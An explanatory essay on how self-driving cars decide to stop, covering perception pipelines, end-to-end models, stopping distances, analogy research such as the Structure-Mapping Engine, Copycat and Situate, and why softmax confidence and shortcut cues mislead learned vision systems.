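# Analogy in self-driving perception: recognising when a situation calls for stopping

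## How a self-driving car decides to stop

A self-driving car, which uses sensors and software in place of a human driver, has to stop in many situations where nothing blocks its path. On the morning of January 12, 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms (hinged signs on the driver's side) were extended. The street has two through-lanes in each direction, no median and a speed limit of 35 mph. Texas law required an oncoming car to stop and stay stopped, even though it was daylight, the road was dry and the car had a clear lane past the bus. These details come from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is investigating why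 Waymo's driverless cars passed buses like this one.

A stopping situation is a scene in which the right action is to stop and stay stopped. Driving on or setting off again too early is a missed stop, and standing still when nothing calls for it is a needless stop. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies analogy, and others argue that people recognise many stopping situations by their similarity to situations they already know, and that driving software fails at some of them because it does not do the same. Judging that claim requires some knowledge of how the software works.

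### From the sensors to the brakes

*A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the traditional design as a pipeline of perception, prediction, planning and control. Perception starts with the sensors. Cameras record colour and texture, so they can pick up a red light or the lettering on a sign. Lidar sends out laser pulses and measures distance from the reflections. Radar works similarly with radio waves and also measures how fast an object is approaching.

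Detection software then searches these data for objects, puts a box around each one and assigns it a category such as car, pedestrian or traffic cone. Tracking software links the boxes from one frame to the next, so that the system treats a pedestrian who appears in successive frames as the same person, with a speed and a direction. Prediction software extends each track a few seconds into the future, often as several possible paths with a probability for each. The planner scores possible trajectories for the car itself on collision risk, compliance with traffic rules, progress and comfort. The controller turns the trajectory with the best score into commands to the steering, motor and brakes. The whole process repeats many times a second.

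In this design, a stop is a trajectory whose speed falls to zero. The planner picks it when every trajectory that keeps moving scores worse, for example because it runs into a predicted box or crosses a stop line while the light is red. Anything that no earlier step has represented therefore cannot change the score. A child hidden behind the bus has no box and no track, so the planner treats the lane as free unless engineers have added a rule about hidden areas.

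Many developers also give the car a detailed map prepared in advance. It typically includes lane edges, stop lines, crossings and speed limits, and links each traffic light to the lanes it controls. The software can then look for lights where the map shows them, and does not have to work out every lane rule from worn paint. But the map does not include anything that arrived after the survey, such as a school bus, a burst water main or a police officer standing in the junction.

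According to Yu and colleagues, the pipeline loses information between modules, relies too much on rules fixed in advance, and is brittle when a scene is ambiguous. For example, when the detector reduces a girl on the kerb to a box labelled "pedestrian", the planner does not receive the information that she is looking at something across the road.

### How learned systems merge the steps

Developers have responded by training the steps together. In an end-to-end system, training sends error signals from the driving output backwards through the whole network and adjusts every earlier part, including what the perception part passes on. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov explaining that "end-to-end" is a way of training a network, and that a network trained this way can still have separate modules.

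Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), for example, describes a model with three main parts. A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and produces objects along with learned numerical descriptions of them. A vision-language model, which is a neural network trained on both images and text, uses the camera data to interpret the scene as a whole. Waymo trained it using Google's Gemini. A "world decoder" uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do, produce map information and generate the car's trajectory. The slides in Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) show the same three parts. The full model is too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller models to imitate it. A separate layer of onboard software then checks each trajectory that the smaller model proposes.

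Tesla relies more on a single network. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI work, said in a talk quoted by Understanding AI that the company used to prefer explicit modules because they were easier to debug. It gave them up because "codifying human values was really difficult". Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports that he contrasted this network with rivals' systems that separate perception, planning and control. The hardware also differs. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* describes Tesla's planned Cybercab as having eight cameras and no lidar or radar. A summary of Elluswamy's views on the page for his talk *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026) adds that the system uses no high-definition maps.

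Understanding AI suggests that both camps probably exaggerate the importance of their architectural differences, noting that Waymo's model would look much like Tesla's without the sensor fusion encoder. Waymo argues for keeping modules partly because engineers who know which objects were in a scene can check whether the encoder found them all, which they can't do with a single network. A trained network need not contain any line of code that tells the car to stop for a school bus. Instead, it learns from examples and tends to slow the car in scenes that resemble those where stopping was right, so whether it stops when it should depends on what that resemblance consists of.

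### Three reasons to stop

The simplest reason to stop is an obstacle, such as a lorry broken down in the lane or a cyclist about to cross in front of the car. For the lorry, the software needs to know its position, its size and that it is not moving. For the cyclist, it also needs to forecast where she will be in two seconds. Detecting obstacles is mostly a matter of geometry and motion, but not entirely. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard vocabulary for vehicle engineers, includes the example of a driverless car that stops for an object apparently too large to drive over. A person looking through the car's cameras sees that it is an empty bag. Lidar can measure a bag's shape accurately, but it cannot measure its weight.

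Another reason to stop is a signal addressed to the car, such as a red light over its lane or a police officer's raised palm at a junction where the lights have failed. The software has to know what the signal means and whether it applies to the car. A red arrow for the turning lane does not apply to a car going straight on, and the officer may be holding back the other street. These rules are conventions, mostly written into law, and nobody could work them out from the positions and speeds of the things in view.

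Then there are scenes that merely imply that the car should not go on. Nothing occupies the lane and nobody has ordered a stop, but what the sensors can pick up is evidence of a danger that they cannot, or that has yet to arrive. Yu and colleagues give the example of a ball that rolls into the street: a system that can reason about the scene infers that a child may follow, and slows before any child is in view. Waymo's example is a vehicle on fire, where the lanes beside it may be physically clear and the car should nevertheless turn round or take another route. The knowledge in both cases is about causes. Children run after balls, and fires spread and give off smoke. (Neither example has to end in a full stop. With enough warning a driver may only slow down or turn off, but carrying on as before is wrong in both.)

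The school bus belongs under two of these headings. Its lights and stop arms are a signal, though a slightly tricky one, since Texas law exempts oncoming traffic when a median or barrier divides the road. The law exists because children may cross the road when a school bus stops. If the signal failed while children were still getting off, a car would still have reason to stop, but a system that had learned only the signal would drive on. A system that had learned only to avoid pedestrians in its path would also drive on until a child stepped into its path.

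Engineers can write a rule for balls and another for burning cars, but no one has a complete list of the situations that imply a stop. Those situations have a long tail, meaning many kinds that are each very rare but together common. The argument about analogy therefore matters most for implied stops, because a driver who meets an unlisted situation needs some other way to decide whether to stop.

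### Who is driving, and within what limits

Whether a missed stop is the machine's error or a person's depends on the kind of system. SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, a driver-assistance system steers and controls speed while a human supervises and remains the driver. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a Level 2 system. An automated driving system (ADS), at Levels 3 to 5, performs the entire driving task. At Level 4, where Waymo places its robotaxis, it must also handle its own failures without a human taking over. The UN rule on driver assistance, as published on EUR-Lex, likewise allows only an ADS to let the driver disengage from the task. Tesla has both kinds of system, since it has also run a robotaxi service in Austin since June 2025.

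The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as certain streets, in daylight, in fair weather. Those conditions can change during a trip, and under SAE International's definitions the ADS itself determines when a change is serious enough to call for its fallback. A car that fails to recognise a flooded road may therefore also fail to recognise that it has left its domain.

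The minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped state that an automated driving system (ADS) tries to reach when it cannot or should not continue. The car may pull onto the shoulder or stop in its lane. The remaining risk can still be high, for example if the car stops in a fast lane. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that follows vehicle rules, a proposed amendment to the draft UN regulation on ADS, which the United Nations (2026) put to member governments in July 2026, would replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in one table.

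Remote assistance is advice that a person elsewhere gives a driverless car when the car meets a situation it cannot handle. If the person steers or brakes, SAE International classes it as remote driving instead. Several companies described their practice in letters to US Senator Edward Markey in early 2026. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) wrote that staff at the truck developer Aurora can only advise, and that the truck follows a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. Waymo takes the same position, and its *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Tesla's letter says its operators may also change a car's path and, as a last resort, drive it directly at up to 10 mph.

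### What a second costs

All of this has to happen while the car is moving. If a car travels at speed $v$, takes a time $t$ to begin braking and then slows at a constant rate $a$, it needs a distance of

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At 40 mph, $v$ is 17.9 m/s. A delay of half a second between the first sensor reading and the first bite of the brakes uses up about 9 m. Braking at 6 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, takes about 27 m more. The total is about 36 m.

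If the software takes one more second to decide, the car covers another 17.9 m without slowing, and the stopping distance grows by half, to a little over 53 m. A car that would have stopped just short of an obstacle without the delay now hits it at about 33 mph.

A car can easily avoid hesitating by braking at the first doubt, but it will then make needless stops, and braking hard for no visible reason endangers whoever is behind it. Recognising the situation early avoids both hesitation and needless stops. With 62 m available, the same car can react in the same half second and stop at a gentle 3 m/s².

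The distance a car covers during a delay also limits what remote assistance can do. Waymo gives the median one-way delay on the connection as about 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those abroad, which at 40 mph is 3 to 4 m of road. But the remote agent also has to look at the scene and answer, and in its letter to Markey, Waymo says the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds". The car travels another 17.9 m in each of those seconds. Waymo says in the same letter that avoiding collisions is the car's job and that remote advice is not meant for it. The car therefore has to make the decision to stop on board, though a remote agent can help it decide whether to set off again.

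A self-driving car recognises some situations more slowly than others. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI that "milliseconds really matter" when an object appears from behind a parked car, and Waymo uses its sensor fusion encoder for such moments. Vision-language models that generate an answer piece by piece can take a long and unpredictable time. Yu and colleagues consider it an unresolved problem that this kind of deliberation conflicts with the demands of vehicle control. The conflict probably matters most for implied stops, since in Waymo's own example the vision-language model supplies the warning about the burning car. Often there is enough time for such a warning. A car travelling at 40 mph has more than eight seconds before it reaches smoke 150 m ahead, though it may have less than one second to react to a ball that comes out from between two parked cars.

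## Recognising a situation by analogy

A driver who brakes for a ball rolling out between parked cars has probably never seen that ball or that street before. In the 2021 Quanta Magazine interview *The Computer Scientist Training AI to Think With Analogies*, Mitchell said that self-driving cars cannot handle situations even slightly different from those in their training, and that people in such situations "use analogies to previous experience". She was talking about the neural networks of that time, and her example was one trained on millions of photographs of bridges. It could probably recognise a bridge over a river in a new photograph, but it could not use what it had learned to interpret the phrase "bridging the gender gap". She did not expect more data to provide that ability, though some people did.

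An analogy in this sense maps a new situation onto a known one by matching their parts according to the relations between them. Someone who answers a friend's story with "the same thing happened to me" is making an analogy. The people and places differ, but who did what to whom and what came of it match. This likeness in how the parts of each situation relate to one another, including what causes what, is called relational similarity. Surface similarity is likeness in appearance, such as colours, shapes and kinds of object.

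### Structure mapping

Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, proposed that people interpret an analogy using implicit rules that carry knowledge from a base (the familiar situation) to a target (the new one). The rules depend only on the form of the descriptions of the two situations. An attribute describes one thing, such as the sun being yellow. A relation connects two or more things, such as the sun attracting a planet. A higher-order relation connects other relations, such as one causing another. In Gentner's theory, people prefer to match relations rather than attributes, and they favour matches that a higher-order relation connects.

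In 1989 Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner, in *The Structure-Mapping Engine*, described a program that carries out such mappings. Mitchell (2021), in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, goes through its steps using Ernest Rutherford's comparison of the atom with the solar system. The program needs both situations as propositions, which a person or another program has to write. A simplified version looks like this:

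| Solar system (base) | Atom (target) |
|---|---|
| attracts(sun, planet) | attracts(nucleus, electron) |
| greater(mass(sun), mass(planet)) | greater(mass(nucleus), mass(electron)) |
| revolves-around(planet, sun) | revolves-around(electron, nucleus) |
| cause(attraction and greater mass, revolving) | |
| yellow(sun) | |

The engine begins with local pairs. It can pair two relations with the same name, and then the objects in the same positions, which gives sun–nucleus and planet–electron. It can also produce bad pairs. If the atom's description also included attracts(electron, nucleus), which is true, the engine would propose sun–electron.

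It then assembles the pairs into the largest consistent sets it can. Each element in a set may have only one partner, so sun–nucleus and sun–electron end up in different sets. Two statements may pair only if the things they are about also pair.

Each set yields candidate inferences, which are statements about the base that connect to the matched ones but have no counterpart in the target. In this example, the engine carries over the "cause" statement, producing the candidate inference that the attraction and the difference in mass make the electron revolve. Finally, the engine scores the sets. Matches connected by a higher-order relation score more than the same number of isolated ones, a preference that Gentner calls systematicity. The sun's colour has no counterpart, but this does not weaken the analogy.

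People can use either kind of similarity. *Analogy just looks like high level perception* (Forbus, Gentner and colleagues, 1998) discusses a pair of pictures, one of a robot repairing something and the other of a repairman working on a robot. People comparing them match either the two robots or the repairing robot with the repairman, and they don't mix the two mappings. The engine also produces both mappings. It usually ranks the one that matches the robot with the repairman higher, but it can prefer the one that matches the two robots if they are alike in enough detail.

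Gentner and Markman (1997), in *Structure Mapping in Analogy and Similarity*, argue that ordinary judgements of similarity use the same process of alignment as analogy. Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues (2017) extend the principles to visual perception, where comparison is faster than in a debate, for example. If they are right, a driver could align two scenes without deliberately reasoning about it.

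Stacy, Gabaldon and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Unforeseen via the Intentional Stance*, used the engine to explain events that nobody had foreseen. They imagine a computer monitoring an unattended petrol station, with two understood episodes stored in memory. In one, a stranger walks up to a customer at the pump and asks for directions. In the other, a car catches fire and the customer runs. In the new episode, a stranger walks up and the customer runs. Neither stored episode matches completely, but a partial analogy with each suggests that the customer ran because the stranger was a threat. The system can call for help even though it has no category for carjacking.

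### Copycat and conceptual slippage

Mitchell's early program Copycat, which came out of her work with Douglas Hofstadter, solves puzzles about strings of letters. For example, if *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *ppqqrrss* change to? A natural answer is *ppqqrrtt*, which requires treating the pair *ss* as the counterpart of the single letter *c*. Hofstadter calls this conceptual slippage, where one concept stands in for a related one so that a new situation fits a known one. Here "group of letters" stands in for "letter".

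A harder puzzle is what *xyz* should change to, because its last letter has no successor. But *xyz* ends at the end of the alphabet, just as *abc* starts at the beginning, so one can read *xyz* backwards. "Last" then becomes "first" and "successor" becomes "predecessor", which gives *wyz*.

Mitchell describes four interacting parts of the program. A concept network stores information about letters, and the distances between linked concepts can change during a run. A workspace holds the program's current interpretation of the strings. Small routines called agents build, and sometimes destroy, groupings and correspondences in the workspace. A number called the temperature measures how badly the current structures fit together. When the temperature is high, the agents act more or less at random. As a coherent interpretation emerges, the temperature falls and the agents act more predictably.

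When Copycat's agents find an instance of a concept, that concept becomes active and triggers more agents to look for other instances. Copycat therefore keeps describing the strings while it compares them. Whether it treats *ppqqrrss* as eight letters or four pairs depends partly on the string beside it.

Drivers also need to make slippages. A driver who knows the stop arm on a school bus, and then sees an adult holding up a hand beside a van, has to treat the hand as if it were the stop arm.

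### Can the description come first?

In a 1992 paper that Forbus and colleagues quote at length, David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter argued that perception is inseparable from the rest of thought "even in principle", and that rigid, hand-written descriptions would be a dead end.

Mitchell illustrates the objection with Joe Biden's remark that he was a bridge to a future generation of leaders. A programmer might represent the Golden Gate Bridge as a relation among three things (the bridge, San Francisco and Marin County) and Biden's bridge as a relation between two (Biden and the next generation). The Structure-Mapping Engine would then fail to pair them. A programmer who already had the analogy in mind could choose descriptions that match, but would then have done the difficult part for the program.

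Forbus and colleagues replied that two processes can depend on each other and still be separate, like breathing and blood circulation. As proof they offered PHINEAS, a program by Brian Falkenhainer that uses the engine as one component. In one run, PHINEAS was given a description of a hot brick in cold water but no theory of heat. It retrieved a case in which liquid flows until two pressures are equal, mapped pressure onto temperature, and proposed that something flows from the brick to the water. The mapping left gaps, such as what served as the pipe. PHINEAS filled them from background knowledge (the brick touches the water), extended the mapping, and tested the result against the observation. The program alternated between describing and mapping but kept them in separate modules.

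They also argued that Copycat was itself hand-tailored, since its designers had set in advance every slippage it could make and how easily. Suppose *abc* changes to *abd*, and the task is to change "Mercury, Venus, Earth" in the same way. Copycat could not answer "Mercury, Venus, Mars" unless someone had already linked "nearer the sun" to "earlier in the alphabet". The engine could, if both descriptions included the relation that one thing is greater than another along some dimension. Copycat's input was also a short list of propositions, like that of the other programs, rather than images. PHINEAS worked with 88 relations in the brick problem, while Copycat worked with 15 in one of its standard puzzles.

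Forbus and colleagues have the stronger argument on the question of principle, because a working loop between two modules is a counterexample to the "even in principle" claim. Mitchell concedes in her 2021 review that Copycat's network was built by hand, that its tuning was somewhat ad hoc, and that the user gave it both situations and it never had to recall one from memory. Her practical complaint still holds, though, because PHINEAS started from qualitative physics and neither side had a program that could turn a photograph into the right propositions.

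A self-driving car has to start from camera images. Both sides also reject a one-way pipeline, in which perception produces a finished description that later steps use without revising. Forbus and colleagues cite an experiment with a drawing of a creature whose hand has an ambiguous bump. People who compared it with a three-pronged creature said that both had three prongs, and people who compared it with a four-pronged one said that both had four, so the comparison determined how they saw the bump. Forbus and colleagues suggest that a candidate inference could likewise prompt a vision system to look again for something it had missed.

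In a car, a few children next to a stationary van might prompt the software to look again for an adult's raised hand, which a detector working from a fixed list would have included in a box labelled "pedestrian". End-to-end training does not obviously provide this ability to look again, because it adjusts perception before the trip, for scenes in general, whereas people's perception of the creature's hand changed with the comparison they were making.

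### Situate, a program that looks for dog-walking

Mitchell's group then began work on Situate, a program intended to apply Copycat's method to photographs. *Active Object Localization in Visual Situations* (Quinn, Rhodes and Mitchell, 2016) describes its first stage. The program covers one situation, walking the dog, and its prototype is a walking person holding a leash attached to a walking dog. Most people would also accept a cyclist with a dog, a walker with several dogs, a dog without a leash, or one dog leading another, and each of these requires a slippage. The group's long-term aim was a program that finds the slippages, explains them and measures how far the image departs from the prototype. The 2016 version had a more modest aim, to find the walker, the dog and the leash quickly.

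Its programmers told it that each photograph contained exactly one of each. From photographs in which people had drawn boxes around the objects, it learned the typical size and shape of each kind of box, and a joint normal distribution over the positions of all three. Once it has found the dog at position $\mathbf{x}_D$, the standard formula for a conditional normal distribution gives the place where it should expect the centre of the leash:

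$$\boldsymbol{\mu}_{L\mid D} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_L + \Sigma_{LD}\,\Sigma_{DD}^{-1}\,(\mathbf{x}_D - \boldsymbol{\mu}_D)$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\mu}_L$ and $\boldsymbol{\mu}_D$ are the average positions of the leash and the dog in training, $\Sigma_{DD}$ is the spread of the dog's position, and $\Sigma_{LD}$ measures how the leash and dog positions vary together. If the dog is further left than usual, the search for the leash shifts left too. Knowing the dog's position also shrinks the area worth searching.

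In each run, the program repeatedly picks an object it has not yet found, draws a box at random from the current distributions and receives a score for how well the box overlaps the true one. The score is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the score is 0.5 or above, the program accepts the box and stops looking for that object. If it is between 0.25 and 0.5, the program keeps the box provisionally, uses it to adjust the likely positions of the other objects, and continues looking for a better one. In one run, the sixth box gave a rough position for the walker (a score of 0.36), the nineteenth located the dog, and by the twenty-sixth the program had found all three objects.

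The experiment used 500 photographs in ten rounds, each with 450 for training and a different 50 for testing. Performance was measured by the median number of boxes the program tried before finding all three objects, with a limit of 1,000. The best version, which also used a map of visually striking areas, needed fewer than 200. Without provisional boxes, the number nearly quadrupled. Four methods that lacked the learned layout failed on most photographs. Even the best version failed on about 75 of the 500, usually because of the leash.

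The scores came from an idealised scorer, which the group calls an oracle. It used the boxes that people had drawn, so the program always received an exact measure of how close it was, which no camera system has. All 500 photographs showed dog-walking, so the experiment measured how fast the program searches, not whether it can recognise the situation. The experiment used only those photographs from the group's collection of 700 that had one human walker, one dog and one leash, so it didn't test slippage over the number of dogs or the absence of a leash.

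Quinn, Conser and colleagues (2017), in *Semantic Image Retrieval via Active Grounding of Visual Situations*, replaced the oracle with trained models. Each candidate box gets one score for how much it looks like, say, a dog-walker and another for how well it fits with the objects found so far. In one photograph, the program first picks the wrong pedestrian as the dog-walker. It then finds the dog and, because that pedestrian is in an odd place relative to it, picks another person instead. This is a small example of description and mapping influencing each other in real photographs.

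This time the group tested recognition. They trained the program on 400 photographs and tested it on 100 others. They added each of the 100 in turn to a pool of 400 photographs that showed no dog-walking, such as ones of people playing with dogs, and the program ranked the pool. The table gives the share of dog-walking photographs that ranked in the top 1, 10 or 100.

| Method | Top 1 | Top 10 | Top 100 |
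|---|---|---|---|
| Situate | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Situate without the learned layout | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| Object detector alone (Faster-RCNN) | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| Objects plus pairwise relations (scene graphs) | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.87 |

Relations helped Situate, but the gain for first place is about the size of the variation between runs (standard deviations of 0.09 and 0.07). The gain is clearer in the top ten. The program still couldn't make slippages, which Quinn and colleagues left for later work, and its scoring rule penalised them. If the program failed to find one of the three objects, the photograph got the lowest possible score, so a dog walking without a leash counted as hardly dog-walking at all, unless the program mistook some other line for a leash. The relations it learned were only the positions, sizes and shapes of boxes. It had no representation of holding or leading,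 or of one thing causing another.

The bottom two rows of the table are almost identical, even though the scene-graph method adds models of relations to the detector. In *Revisiting Visual Grounding*, Conser, Watson and colleagues (2019) compared the original version of that method, which Justin Johnson and colleagues published in 2015, with a baseline that ignored relations and took the most confident box for each object. Across 150 queries such as "clear glasses on woman", the two did equally well. For more than 90 per cent of the queries, the score with relations was close to a straight-line function of the score without them.

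The relation models were weak, but the test data made this hard to see. For a query like "black tire on road", every tyre in a matching photograph was black and on a road, so finding any tyre was enough. Conser and colleagues then made seven cleaner queries, including "person on horse", and the relation models still added next to nothing. A system with parts built to represent relations can therefore do well on a test about relations by detecting only the objects.

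### A van, a billboard and a school bus

Suppose the known situation is a school bus letting children off, seen from an oncoming car. The car now meets (a) a white van that children are climbing out of while an adult holds up a hand to the traffic, and (b) a long yellow billboard with a picture of a stop sign.

| School bus letting children off | (a) Van | (b) Billboard |
|---|---|---|
| *Attributes* | | |
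| Something is yellow | no | yes |
| It is about as long as a bus | no | yes |
| There is a red octagon | no | yes |
| The octagon bears the word STOP | no | yes |
| Red lights are flashing | no | no |
| Some of the figures are child-sized | yes | no |
| *Shared attributes* | *1 of 6* | *4 of 6* |
| *Relations* | | |
| Children are leaving a vehicle | yes | no |
| The vehicle hides some of them from drivers | yes | no |
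| The children may cross the driver's lane | yes | no |
| Someone in charge of them tells drivers to stop | yes | no |
| That person does so because they may cross | yes | no |
| *Shared relations* | *5 of 5* | *0 of 5* |

The van shares the bus's relations, whereas the billboard shares the bus's appearance. A driver who maps the bus onto the van can carry over the candidate inference that they should wait until the children are clear of the road.

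The counts depend on who writes the rows, as Mitchell's objection suggests. Someone could add "stands near the road" as a relation and give the billboard a point, although the Structure-Mapping Engine would give that match little weight because nothing else connects to it. The wording of the fourth relation matters more. If the bus were described as "extends(driver, stop arm)" and the van as "raises(adult, hand)", the basic engine would find no match. It would need a slippage, or a programmer who had already described both actions as telling drivers to stop.

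The mapping can also carry over too much. The Texas law that protects a school bus doesn't protect a family's van in the same way, and an adult with a raised hand generally has no authority to stop traffic unless she is a police officer or an official crossing guard. The driver may have good reason to wait without having the legal duty that a school bus creates. Software that treated every such van as a school bus would make needless stops, for instance when the last child was already indoors. Forbus and colleagues call candidate inferences surmises, and each one needs checking against the scene.

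### What other methods would do with the van

A closed-set classifier, which must assign every input to one of a fixed list of categories, could correctly label the van "van" and the people "pedestrian". Engineers could add the category "vehicle letting children off" and train on examples of it, but a label does not contain a mapping, so it would not show that the hand plays the role of the stop arm. Labels for whole events can also be ambiguous. When Stacy and colleagues matched simulated behaviours to typical sequences of events, episodes of sheltering from the weather fitted the sequence for chopping wood perfectly, and they gave such ambiguity as a reason for turning to analogy.

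Nearest-neighbour search finds the stored case that shares the most features with the new one. If it compares only the attributes in the table, the billboard is nearer to the school bus than the van is. If it weights all eleven rows equally, the van is nearer, because it shares six rows with the bus and the billboard shares four. The search can therefore use more than surface similarity and work well if its features include the relations, but it doesn't show which parts of the two cases correspond.

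A rule such as "stop for a school bus with its arms out" doesn't cover a van that children are getting out of. Whoever wrote the rule can widen it to any vehicle that children are leaving, and it will then handle the van as well as an analogy would. But that person has to think of the van first, and may well do so by analogy with the bus.

Prediction is the closest alternative to analogy. If the software forecasts that a child may step out from behind the van, the planner has a reason to wait, whether or not anything resembled a school bus. The software has to make that forecast before it has started tracking the child. It might learn to do so from thousands of earlier vans, or infer the risk by analogy with a school bus. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that some researchers consider prediction, common sense or the recall of useful memories to be the key to AI, and that she finds analogy at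 the centre of each. Her claim is about how these abilities work, and a driving system that predicted well enough by other means would not depend on its being true.

### The argument in four premises

In the form that matters for driving, the argument runs as follows.

1. Roads keep producing situations unlike those in the training data.
2. In some of these the right action is to stop, although neither an obstacle nor a signal on the software's list calls for it.
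3. Recognising such situations takes relational similarity to known ones.
4. Learned perception relies largely on surface similarity.

If all four hold, cars that depend on learned perception will keep failing to stop in situations that human drivers find obvious. More training data would remove failures that resemble the new examples but leave others. The reliance on appearance alone would cause needless stops for things like the billboard. These cars might still crash no more often than people do, since the situations may be rare and people have failings of their own. A car would not need to run Copycat, because any method that picked up the right relations would work.

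Each premise could turn out to be false. Companies could show that new kinds of situation stop appearing as a fleet's mileage grows. This is more likely for a service confined to certain streets and weather than for a car that people can take anywhere.

Engineers might also turn every implied stop into an obstacle or a signal. A rule to slow down beside any stationary vehicle that could hide a pedestrian covers much of the danger from the van, and the car doesn't need to recognise that someone is letting children off. But the car would also slow down beside every stopped delivery van. This approach would refute the second premise only if the general rules caught the dangerous cases without constant needless slowing.

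Even people may not need relational similarity to recognise when to stop. Forbus and colleagues report that retrieving a case from memory is "a stupider, more surface driven, less structurally sensitive process" than mapping two cases that are already in view. In *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) describes early findings that people tend to retrieve cases by surface features and often fail to think of an analogous case even when they can be shown to remember it, though she notes that other researchers later disputed these claims. Forbus and colleagues think retrieval by overall likeness makes sense, because things that look alike tend to act alike. If drivers mostly recognise danger that way, then Mitchell's account of what people do is at least incomplete. For machines, relational similarity would prove unnecessary if a system reliably stopped in unfamiliar situations using appearance alone, or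 simply by slowing whenever a scene looked strange.

To test the premise that learned perception relies on appearance, researchers would have to vary appearance and relations separately. They could build many pairs like the van and the billboard, keep them out of the training data, and see which of the two the car stops for. A system that consistently waited for the van and drove past the billboard would refute the premise. The scene-graph results support it, but they concern a method from 2015 and are weak evidence about the networks in today's cars. A high score on ordinary driving data wouldn't show whether a system relies on appearance or relations if the children in those data nearly always get off yellow buses.

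## How a car takes a new scene for a known one

Whether a driving system relies on surface similarity depends on how its engineers build and train it. Many perception systems contain a closed-set classifier, which assigns each object to one of a fixed list of categories. If those categories are pedestrian, cyclist and vehicle, the classifier has to label a rolled-up carpet standing on the kerb as one of them.

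### A forced choice

The classifier gives each category a score, with a higher score for a better match. A function called softmax then converts the scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into shares that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

A clear view of someone walking might score 4 for pedestrian, 1 for cyclist and 0.5 for vehicle. The exponentials are 54.60, 2.72 and 1.65, so the share for pedestrian is 54.60 out of 58.97, or about 93 per cent. The carpet might score −6, −9 and −9.5. All of these are poor matches, but the share for pedestrian is again about 93 per cent.

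The results are the same because softmax uses only the gaps between the scores, which are 3 and 3.5 in both cases. Adding the same number $c$ to every score multiplies every exponential by $e^c$, and that factor cancels. The percentage therefore reflects how far the score for "pedestrian" exceeds the scores for the other categories on the network's list, not how much the object resembles the pedestrians in the training data. Software that acts on any label above 90 per cent would treat the carpet and the walker alike.

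Engineers could look at the raw scores instead, and these do carry some information about familiarity. But ordinary training only compares the categories with one another, so nothing in it fixes the overall level of the scores. (Detectors of unfamiliar input, which a later section covers, try to measure familiarity separately.)

A figure of 93 per cent can still be accurate for some kinds of object. If engineers collect 1,000 test objects that each received 93 per cent and find that about 930 of the labels are right, they can trust the figure for similar objects. The test provides no evidence about carpets unless it included some.

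Adding an "other" category helps only if its training examples resemble the new thing and the rest of the software responds sensibly to the label. Uber's test cars had such a category in 2018, but one of them still hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona.

### Cues that happen to work

During training, software runs the network on a labelled image, computes a loss, and adjusts the network to reduce it. The loss is usually $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the share the network gave to the correct category. The push on the correct category's score has size $1 - p$, so it is 0.5 at $p = 0.5$ and only 0.01 at $p = 0.99$.

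Training favours any cue that predicts the label, even one unrelated to why the label is right. Researchers often call such a cue a shortcut. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 scenes of children getting out of a vehicle, and the vehicle is a yellow bus in 998 of them. A network that learns to react to large yellow objects will soon be confident and correct on those 998 scenes, which will then hardly change it. Only the other two would push it towards using what the children are doing. Colour is also much easier for a network to find than "these people are leaving that vehicle and may cross in front of it". Similarly, in the scene-graph test, finding any tyre was enough to find a black tyre on a road.

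Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, describes vision models misidentifying what they see. One group of researchers put four black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a vision model labelled it a 45 mph speed limit sign. Another group got a model to mislabel an image by changing a single pixel. Models also failed to recognise familiar objects in unusual poses, such as a motorcycle lying on the ground after an accident.

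The sticker and pixel examples are weaker evidence than the motorcycle example. The researchers were looking for changes that would fool the model, so their success shows that it used different cues than people do, but not how often it would misread an ordinary street. Motorcycles do end up on the ground after accidents, and a car behind one then needs to stop.

Cummings attributes these failures to a lack of top-down reasoning, in which expectations fill in what the senses miss. A driver who sees half a stop sign behind a branch infers the other half, and a driver on a snowy road infers where the lane line runs. In her account, machine learning builds upwards from edges and patterns without modelling cause and effect. Her claim that a partly hidden sign is "impossible to interpret" for a vision algorithm was probably too strong even for the systems of 2021 she was describing, because engineers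 can train algorithms on partly hidden signs. Her argument holds up better for situations in which every object is familiar. She describes a driverless shuttle behind a lorry that was slowly reversing to make room for a manoeuvre. The lorry driver expected the shuttle to back up too, as a human driver would have. The shuttle had no rule for this and could not reverse, and the two collided.

### What comes with the label

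Prediction software often uses an object's label to predict how it will move. For example, it may assume that a vehicle in a lane will follow the lane and that a traffic cone will stay where it is. These assumptions are usually right and save a lot of computation. But when the label is wrong, the software also applies the wrong assumption about movement, and the planner that uses its prediction cannot trace the mistake back to the label.

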